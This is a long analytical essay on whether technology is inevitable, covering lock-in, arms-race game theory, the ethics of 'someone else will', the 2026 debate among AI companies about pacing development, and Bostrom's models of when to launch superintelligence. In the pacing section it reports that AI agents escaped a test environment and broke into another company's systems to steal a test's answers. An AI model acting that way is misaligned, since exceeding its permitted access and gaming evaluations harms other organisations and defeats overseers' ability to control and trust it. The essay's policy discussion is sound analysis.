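| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

Kay concluded that QWERTY would beat Dvorak in every rerun of history. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* reports a rival explanation, that the layout developed over several years in response to telegraph operators who used typewriters to transcribe Morse code. On either account, there were good reasons for the layout.

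But Kay's own history supports the idea of lock-in. From 1897 the Underwood company sold typewriters whose arms struck the paper from the front. This design removed QWERTY's advantage, and Dvorak would have jammed less, but Underwood used QWERTY because it was already the standard. Kay also doubts that QWERTY was the best possible layout even for the early machines. Its inventor, Christopher Sholes, might have found a different one that worked as well, and people would probably be using that one today. If history were rerun, the keyboard might always be one that avoided jams, but its letters could be arranged differently.

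In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan described a case with higher stakes, arguing that light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power largely because the US Navy had chosen them for submarines, which gave them a lead in experience that other designs never made up. Nobody knows whether gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would have been better, because they never received comparable investment. Most claims of harmful lock-in face this difficulty, since a technology that loses early is rarely developed far enough for anyone to tell how good it could have become.

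### Replaying history

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy considers how far path dependence affects technology as a whole. He starts with a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. Gould thought even a tiny early change would send evolution down a radically different path.

Researchers can't replay the history of a civilization, but they can run small-scale replays, and Clancy thinks these show path dependence that is at least big enough to notice. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published a famous one in 2006, using songs instead of technologies. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate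 "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

The songs that did best among the uninfluenced visitors rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could end up almost anywhere. One song of middling quality came first in one world and 40th in another. The experiment shows that quality can limit the role of luck without removing it. It can't show how large that role is for steam engines, because songs don't depend on one another as inventions do, and choosing a song takes little money or effort.

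Clancy's case for strong path dependence begins with the number of possible technologies. New inventions often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. People explore only some of these combinations, rather haphazardly, and ideas that get an early lead tend to attract further work.

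He then gives reasons why contingency may have limits. Most combinations may be useless, which would leave inventors with far fewer real options than there are combinations. The regularities of nature are the same for everyone, and people can probably discover them in many ways. Unlike evolution, inventors can also survey the possibilities in advance.

Clancy concludes that policy can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but suspects that major technological paradigms will tend to appear eventually. This is a judgement based on many areas of research, not a measurement. Clancy's view is compatible with Bostrom's completion conjecture, but not with the Mechanize founders' claim that technologies will arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose.

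### Societies that took other paths

Kelly and the Mechanize founders looked for similarities between societies that had developed separately. Maas's *No True Scotland* (2026), part of a series on technological contingency, draws on a collection of surprising differences. Cahokia, a large settlement in pre-Columbian North America, dominated its region without a writing system. In the Pacific, Marshall Islands navigators used charts made of sticks as memory aids. Maas thinks such cases show that societies had more workable options than people usually assume.

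The wheel is especially hard for determinists to explain. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. A common explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He overstates how easy the alternative was, since wheels are of little use on steep mountain paths, but the Aztecs still knew of the wheel and did not develop its most obvious use.

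A determinist can object that premodern societies tell us little about modern economies. Heilbroner made a version of this argument when he returned to determinism later in his career. He thought capitalism acts as an "economic force field" that gives technical change a direction, so historians can say much more about its path in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China.

Maas replies that nobody has found a defensible way to decide which societies count as technological. If the test is whether a society had particular inventions, the claim that all technological societies converged on them is circular. Monuments are a poor test because wooden buildings and oral traditions leave few traces. Counting only societies that contributed to the Industrial Revolution is also difficult, since historians disagree about whether its main cause was cheap coal, a large population, printing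 or a culture of improvement. Maas therefore recommends including premodern cases and weighing each on its merits, but grants that recent societies are probably more informative.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to exclude premodern evidence altogether, but Heilbroner's point does not depend on where the line between premodern and modern falls. If competition pushes societies towards the same tools, those with little contact should differ most, and the Aztecs had no contact with Europe before the Spanish arrived. Modern companies and states watch one another constantly and can copy a successful technology within a few years. Premodern cases are therefore strong evidence that alternatives can work, but weaker evidence that they could survive in a connected world.

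### Could science have been different?

The limits Clancy places on contingency depend partly on the idea that different societies would discover the same facts about nature. Pinch and Bijker reject any special status for scientific knowledge. They follow a school of sociologists who explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. On this approach, if a sociologist explains belief in N-rays, a supposed form of radiation from the early twentieth century, by social pressure, they should not explain belief in X-rays by the fact that X-rays exist.

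The philosopher Ian Hacking posed the question more precisely around 2000: if scientists have correctly answered a question, would any other successful investigation of the same subject have reached equivalent results? Inevitabilists answer yes, and contingentists answer no. Hacking's main example of a contingentist was Andrew Pickering, who argued in 1984 that physics could have been just as successful without developing the idea of quarks.

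Inevitabilists often respond by asking to see this alternative physics. The philosopher Léna Soler has argued that contingentists need not accept the challenge. It would be hard to meet, since thousands of physicists took decades to build the existing theory, and no philosopher could produce a rival of the same quality alone. But without an example, it is hard to know whether an equally successful alternative was ever possible.

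Quantum mechanics is a partial example. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory that describes the world very differently from the standard interpretation but makes the same experimental predictions. The philosopher James Cushing argued in 1994 that physicists might well have adopted such a theory in the 1920s if events had gone slightly differently. Because the predictions match, engineers who believed Bohm's theory could have built the same transistors. The theories scientists accept can therefore depend on historical accident without much changing which technologies are possible, though a different theory might have changed when people thought of them.

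### Replies to the Mechanize essay

Drago calls the Mechanize position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. He accepts that some inventions require others, but argues that people with similar technology can choose what to work on first. For example, nothing about computers requires tools for attacking them to come before tools for defending them.

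Drago's best example is renewable energy, which he offers in reply to the Mechanize founders' argument about substitutes. He points out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time. Governments and investors paid to develop renewable energy before it could compete, and its costs fell until it could. The founders may be right that restraint depends on substitutes, but people can sometimes create them. Drago hopes to do the same in AI with systems that help workers instead of replacing them. Whether these could stay competitive is uncertain, because keeping a person involved makes such a system acceptable but also slower and more expensive to run.

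Some of Drago's other examples show only that people can make a technology arrive sooner. He cites the Moon landings, Google's decision to publish the design behind today's language models, and the donations that launched OpenAI. One determined government or company may be enough to speed up a technology, but preventing one requires the cooperation of everyone able to build it.

Other critics stress rare events in which one person's decision mattered greatly. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had retaliated, the later history of computing might have been very different. Bostrom's conjecture allows for this possibility because it applies only if technological development continues, but the Mechanize founders' statement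 that the course of civilization "has already been fixed" does not.

Keller's *Water Above the Ocean* criticises the essay but largely accepts technological determinism. The founders compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and Keller answers that not all water has reached the sea, since some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. He also thinks the route matters even when the destination is fixed. In his view, Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller acknowledges that delay also does harm, because some people will die without technologies that could have saved them.

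The two sides could agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Determinists can accept that people influence the dates, order and design of technologies, and still expect the most useful capabilities to arrive eventually. Their critics can share that expectation for technologies that bring large advantages, but think a thirty-year delay or a safer design is worth fighting for. The two sides would still disagree about how much influence people have when rivals are racing to build the same thing.

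## The view that each developer must build because others will

A government may believe that people could stop a technology and still conclude that it has to build it, because it expects its rivals to. This is the claim of strategic necessity. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If we do not develop the technology, a rival will.
2. We would be much worse off if the rival had it and we did not.
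3. Joining the race adds less danger than falling behind would.
4. We have no other way to stop the rival or protect ourselves, such as a treaty, at a cost we can accept.
5. Therefore we have to develop the technology.

People who argue this way often defend the claim that a rival will build the technology, but not the argument's other assumptions. One is that falling behind is dangerous, which is not always true. A state without nuclear weapons may have to give in to a neighbour that has them, but the only consequence of not having supersonic airliners was slower flights. Another is that the rival will build whatever the developer does, when the rival's plans may depend on the developer's. If two states each build a weapon only because they expect the other to, each makes the other's prediction come true.

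Even a sound argument of this kind may show only that a state needs a technology, not that it needs it first. A state that could copy a weapon within a few months might be safe enough in second place. Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition weeds out societies with weaker tools, works over generations, so we can infer little from it about a lead of a few months.

### A race between two developers

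Suppose that two companies are working on a technology worth 100 in total. Each can race, or hold back to take precautions. If both make the same choice they split the prize, and if only one races it takes everything. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. A catastrophe wipes out the prize and costs each company a further L. With these invented numbers, a company can expect:

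- 0.95 × 50 − 0.05L = 47.5 − 0.05L if both hold back
- 0.80 × 100 − 0.20L = 80 − 0.2L if it races alone
- −0.2L if only its rival races
- 0.60 × 50 − 0.40L = 30 − 0.4L if both race

If the rival races, racing is better when 30 − 0.4L is more than −0.2L, that is, when L is below 150. If the rival holds back, racing is better when 80 − 0.2L is more than 47.5 − 0.05L, that is, when L is below about 217.

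| Loss from a catastrophe (L) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 60 | −20 | −10 |
| 180 | 38.5 | 44 | −36 | −42 |
| 300 | 32.5 | 20 | −60 | −90 |

If the loss is 100, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and each expects −10, although each could have expected 42.5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 180, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other. If it is 300, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma.

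So the argument "others will, therefore we must" holds in this game only if the loss is below 150. A company that puts the loss at 180 and is certain its rival will race should hold back, because a second racer would double the chance of a catastrophe. It has a reason to race only if it expects the rival to hold back.

The companies may also disagree about how large the loss would be. If one estimates it at 100 and the other at 300, the first races and the second holds back, and both face a 20% chance of catastrophe. A single company with a low estimate is enough to raise the danger for everyone, a problem related to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

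In the game so far, a company loses nothing more than its share of the prize when its rival wins. Governments usually fear something worse, such as domination by an enemy. Suppose a rival's victory also lowers the loser's payoff by 50. Holding back alone then yields −0.2L − 40, and racing is the better reply to a racer whenever L is below 350. The best reply to a rival that holds back does not change. If L is between about 217 and 350, each side does best by doing whatever the other does. When L is 300, for example, racing against a racer yields −90 and holding back yields −100. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 32.5 and racing yields only 20.

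This is an assurance game, in which neither side wants to break a promise to hold back if it is confident that the other is keeping its word. Good inspections may therefore be enough to sustain an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties because each side gains by cheating.

### How the number of racers and their knowledge affect the danger

Real developers can choose how many precautions to take, as well as whether to race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in which each of n teams chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. It then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. When μ is large, differences in capability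 affect who wins much more than differences in safety do.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

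In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own victory riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en.

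Adding teams reduces safety, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to make a victory safe. Lower enmity between teams increases safety; with five teams and μ = 2, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
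|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the strongest team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

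Adding a team can reduce the danger. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams gamble on safety, and the winner of a larger field is rarely weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. In most other cases, Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams meant more danger, and they recommended encouraging teams to merge.

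The model assumes that somebody will build the technology, so it cannot show whether anyone has to. It does count against the claim that joining a race changes nothing because the race is already under way, since an extra team in the model usually leads the others to take fewer precautions. But all the teams in the model have the same motives, so it cannot show whether an unusually careful newcomer would do more good than harm. The result about knowledge is less of a problem for arms inspectors than it appears, because they could check a laboratory's precautions without revealing its progress to rivals.

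### "If I don't, someone else will"

Individuals use a simpler argument. An engineer who takes a job designing weapons may say that if they turned it down, someone else would accept it, so their choice makes no difference. At most, this reasoning shows that taking the job does no harm, not that the engineer has to take it.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that people should count their share of a harm even if it is too small to notice.

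The bandit example counters the claim that one person's contribution to a weapon is tiny. The claim that someone else would do the work is harder to counter, because a bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans in the village, while a scientist who resigns may leave the weapon just as likely. Glover thought that side effects could still matter, since a refusal may encourage others to refuse. But he was suspicious of refusing at any cost. The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had urged people to let the lie come into the world, but not through them, and Glover worried that this attitude puts a person's own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare.

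Derek Parfit replied to the argument more directly in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit held that they still act wrongly, because together they kill someone who would have lived if both had acted differently. By the same reasoning, an engineer and the colleagues waiting to take the job could be jointly responsible, and each to blame, for a weapon that none of them could have prevented alone.

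Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. If every part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a disaster, a designer who ignores such chances will build a dangerous reactor, because it has so many parts. Small chances also matter when a developer refuses to build something, because it is rarely certain that someone else will build it just as soon. Suppose that a weapon designer's refusal has a 5% chance of delaying the weapon by a year, and that during that year the weapon would have added 0.1% to the chance of a war that kills ten million people. The refusal would save 500 lives on average, even though it would probably have no effect.

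Sometimes the replacement would be worse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Utilitarians seem bound to tell George to accept, and Williams used the case to argue that they give too little weight to a person's deepest commitments. Even someone who ignores those commitments has to ask how much George could slow the work, and whether he would still want to after ten years in the job.

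The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944 because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Near the end of that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its programme, and he left on Christmas Eve. Writers often describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience.

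The other scientists went on working, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. As the replacement argument would predict, Rotblat's departure had not stopped the project. But his case counts against the claim of strategic necessity, because the rival whose bomb had justified the project was no longer building one. In a 1985 article, Rotblat recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they hoped to end the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

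### The pacing debate among AI companies

Anthropic has justified its own existence with an argument much like George's. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company called its work a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety in the lead. The argument assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that the benefits of the company's caution outweigh any harm it does by speeding up the race.

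In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Semafor summarised the essay as saying that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Amodei proposed to reconcile these aims by denying China advanced chips, which would give the democracies time to be careful.

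By June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. Its *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help (recursive self-improvement), but called this "not inevitable". According to Quartz (2026), the company argued against pausing alone because this would change who leads without starting the wider discussion that the world needs. A credible pause would require several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. This would be difficult because training an AI system is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and any company that cheated could take the lead.

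The claim that a lone pause would mainly change who leads is plausible if the pause is long and the other laboratories are close behind and don't pause too. But every laboratory can use the same claim as an excuse, by saying that the others would overtake it. Competition also seems able to erode a promise that one company makes alone. Quartz also reported that Anthropic had weakened an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, and had attributed the change to a political climate that favoured national competitiveness.

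In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. A week later 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (letter reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

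Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated this as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory would want to race even if it knew that the others had stopped. If the signatories mean what they say, their position is closer to an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it could be sure that the others would too. That would fit their emphasis on tools for checking compliance. The letter can't show how the companies would behave if a large prize were within reach and their rivals had stopped.

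In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. In 2023, he had seen little point in a pause because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

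Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and need government support.

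Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of the month, but the United States had no new law on the matter eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

At the end of November Amodei proposed one. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold.

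Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had also acted alone, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a model that advances the field to improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A company can therefore slow down somewhat without waiting for others, but not for long if it wants to keep its lead.

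Amodei (2026) nonetheless describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. If a company would give up the technology once it thought the danger too great, whatever its rivals did, its case for building rests on its estimate of the danger as well as on what its rivals do.

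### Doubts about the companies' motives

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, said in September that the companies did not need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay partly supports him. But a company that wants to slow down only if its rivals do needs some way to bind them, and being allowed to slow down alone does not give it one.

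In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can spread the fixed cost of compliance over one family of models, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. Carney (2026) makes the charge differently in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that the companies have no need to capture the rules because they originated them.

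Critics who favour regulation share some of this distrust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position would gain from a rule that preserved the current ranking. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money.

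These are good reasons for someone other than the companies to write the rules. They don't show that the danger is imaginary or that the rules would fail, because a measure can help the company that wrote it and still protect the public. The cost to small firms depends on the details. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, applies mandatory testing only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small developers. But such an exemption would also cover smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which worry safety advocates too.

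Another objection applies even if Anthropic means well. Amodei describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company with good safety practices pushes others to copy them. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate, and on that view the benefit of others copying them doesn't make up for the added racing. Someone who thought the precautions nearly sufficient could reasonably conclude the opposite.

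### Whether China would stop

The argument that rivals will build the technology anyway is more convincing when many of them are ready to step in. Borretti's point that only a few firms can push AI forward therefore weakens it. Few companies could replace a leading one that stopped, and an agreement would need few signatures. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti adds that only the United States and China are in the race. But two rivals are enough for a prisoner's dilemma, so they would still need an agreement, though having so few makes one easier to reach.

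American officials doubt that China would join an agreement to slow down. In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. People who hold this view consider those who propose a slowdown naive about China. Amodei partly agrees with them, since he wants the United States to keep its lead and its controls on chip exports while it seeks an agreement.

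Others think Amodei himself exaggerates the threat. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country might lead in only some capabilities, or by only a few weeks, and a slightly better model would not by itself bring military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China raced harder in response, the attempt to stay ahead would create the rival that Amodei's argument assumes already exists.

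Borretti responds to "if we don't, China will" by arguing that the Chinese can also understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic. Neither country wants to destroy itself, so self-interest should lead both to cooperate. In terms of the two-company game, Borretti expects both sides to consider the potential loss too large to justify racing. That would remove the dilemma only if both governments agreed with this assessment. A government that considered the danger remote would still think the potential gain worth racing for. Bessent's remark suggests that in September at least one influential official feared a Chinese lead more than an accident.

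Around the time of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If both governments use it to report their own accidents, the hotline could give each some evidence of how seriously the other takes the danger, though it would not oblige either country to slow down.

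## The view that developing the technology is a duty

Some people who think a technology is morally necessary point to everyone who suffers and dies while it does not exist. Others argue that a civilization that permanently stopped advancing would lose most of its potential.

These two arguments have different implications for timing. A cure that arrives in 200 years is useless for saving people who are alive today, but a 200-year wait hardly matters if the aim is to secure a future of millions of years, as long as the technology eventually arrives and causes no disaster on the way.

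A developer can claim credit only for the difference it makes. About 170,000 people die every day. If a company made a technology that could prevent all these deaths available a month sooner, it would save about five million people. That is an enormous benefit, but it is far fewer people than the technology would eventually save, and a small increase in the risk of a catastrophe could cancel it.

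### The cost of delay in *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated the loss from delay if possible future people count as much as living ones. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, or 3 × 10^9 seconds, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than 10^13 (ten trillion) possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

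Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Extinction would eliminate the whole future, while delay would use up only a small part of it. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the chance of having it by one percentage point is as bad as shortening it by ten million years. No policy is likely to delay technology by more than decades or centuries, so even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than any speed people could gain.

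Existential risk is the chance of an event that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A permanent halt to technological development could be such an event. The argument therefore supports both a duty to develop advanced technology eventually and a duty not to hurry. Later writers have mostly taken up its concern with extinction. According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, they often use that phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from expanding late.

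The conclusion assumes that it is a loss when happy people never come into existence. Many philosophers deny this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, so only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters. Bostrom noted in 2003 that speed matters much more on such a view. People alive today could benefit from a distant future only if medicine advanced quickly enough to keep them alive, so someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

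### The surgery analogy

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked through this trade-off for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI often do. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk accumulates until the patient dies anyway. Bostrom answers the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by arguing that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

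His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, their yearly risk of death might stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

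(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. At that risk, launching would be better if one cares only about the expected length of existing lives, but this doesn't mean that anyone should launch if they could wait. When a reader objected that the model implies that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that it shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that it leaves out much that matters.

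The argument also assumes the medical benefits. Superintelligence might be safe but fail to stop ageing, or stop it too late for most people now alive. Suppose a safe launch has only a 10% chance of raising lifespan to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves it at 40. The expected lifespan after a safe launch is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the limit is 25%. The result therefore holds even with considerable doubt about the medical benefits, because 1,400 years is such a large gain.

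Ordinary research might also defeat ageing without superintelligence. If it had a 25% chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 380 years, and the limit would be 73%. This possibility matters more for when to develop superintelligence than for the choice between developing it now and never. Bostrom notes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, postponing superintelligence by 50 years might make sense, since most of them could expect to live to see it.

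### How long to wait

The decision becomes harder when waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose that 2.5% of people die each year, a constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls at a rate k as researchers make progress, so after t years it is p = 0.5e^(−kt). A person's chance of living to see a successful launch is

e^(−0.025t) × (1 − p).

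A slightly longer wait has a cost, because people who would have benefited die in the meantime, and a gain, because the launch becomes safer. The chance is highest when the two are equal, which happens when

0.025 × (1 − p) = kp, or p/(1 − p) = 0.025/k.

If k is 0.05, the best time to launch is after about 8 years, when the risk has fallen to one in three. A person then has a 54% chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50% if the launch happens immediately. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 11%, but that person's chance would fall to 42% because more than half of the people alive at the start would have died.

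The best wait is 0 years if k is 0.01, about 9 years if it is 0.1 and 3 years if it is 1. When safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a fuller model that counts years of life, where most of the best delays are under ten years. He finds long waits worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate.

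However, a constant death rate of 2.5% overstates the harm of a short delay. 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The constant rate gives the right life expectancy, but most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The next table repeats the calculation with a yearly risk of death of 0.8%, and with an invented risk of 0.1% that some other catastrophe ends humanity.

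| Rate at which launch risk falls (k) | Best wait at 2.5% a year | Best wait at 0.8% a year | Best wait at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 years | 12 years | 170 years |
| 0.05 | 8 years | 26 years | 65 years |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 19 years | 39 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |

For people now alive, the right answer lies between the 2.5% and 0.8% columns, because their death rate will rise as they age. The 0.1% column is for someone who wants humanity to survive but doesn't mind which generation launches the technology, and who would usually wait for decades, sometimes for more than a century. So people who agree about every technical fact can still disagree by a lifetime about when to launch, because some care about the survival of people now alive and others about the survival of humanity.

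### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Bostrom's formula for years of life gives a best wait of 8.7 years when the starting risk is 50% and k is 0.05. The wait rises to about 15 years if people discount future years by 3% a year simply because they come later. This discount greatly reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, but it barely changes how much the danger of dying soon counts.

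A better life after the launch can reverse this effect, because impatient people mind a delay more when the life they are waiting for is much better. If people discount at 3% and expect life to become twice as good, the best wait is under 6 years. If they expect it to become ten times as good, the best wait is about three months. But in this example, however good life after the launch might be, an immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 52%. Above that level, waiting raises the chance of reaching the better life enough to outweigh the delay.

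Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom allows for this by making the value of a life rise more slowly than its length, which favors later launches. His main version uses an estimate from health economics, but it still assumes that people are quite willing to gamble. Someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 102 years. Anyone who would refuse that bet should want a longer wait than the model implies.

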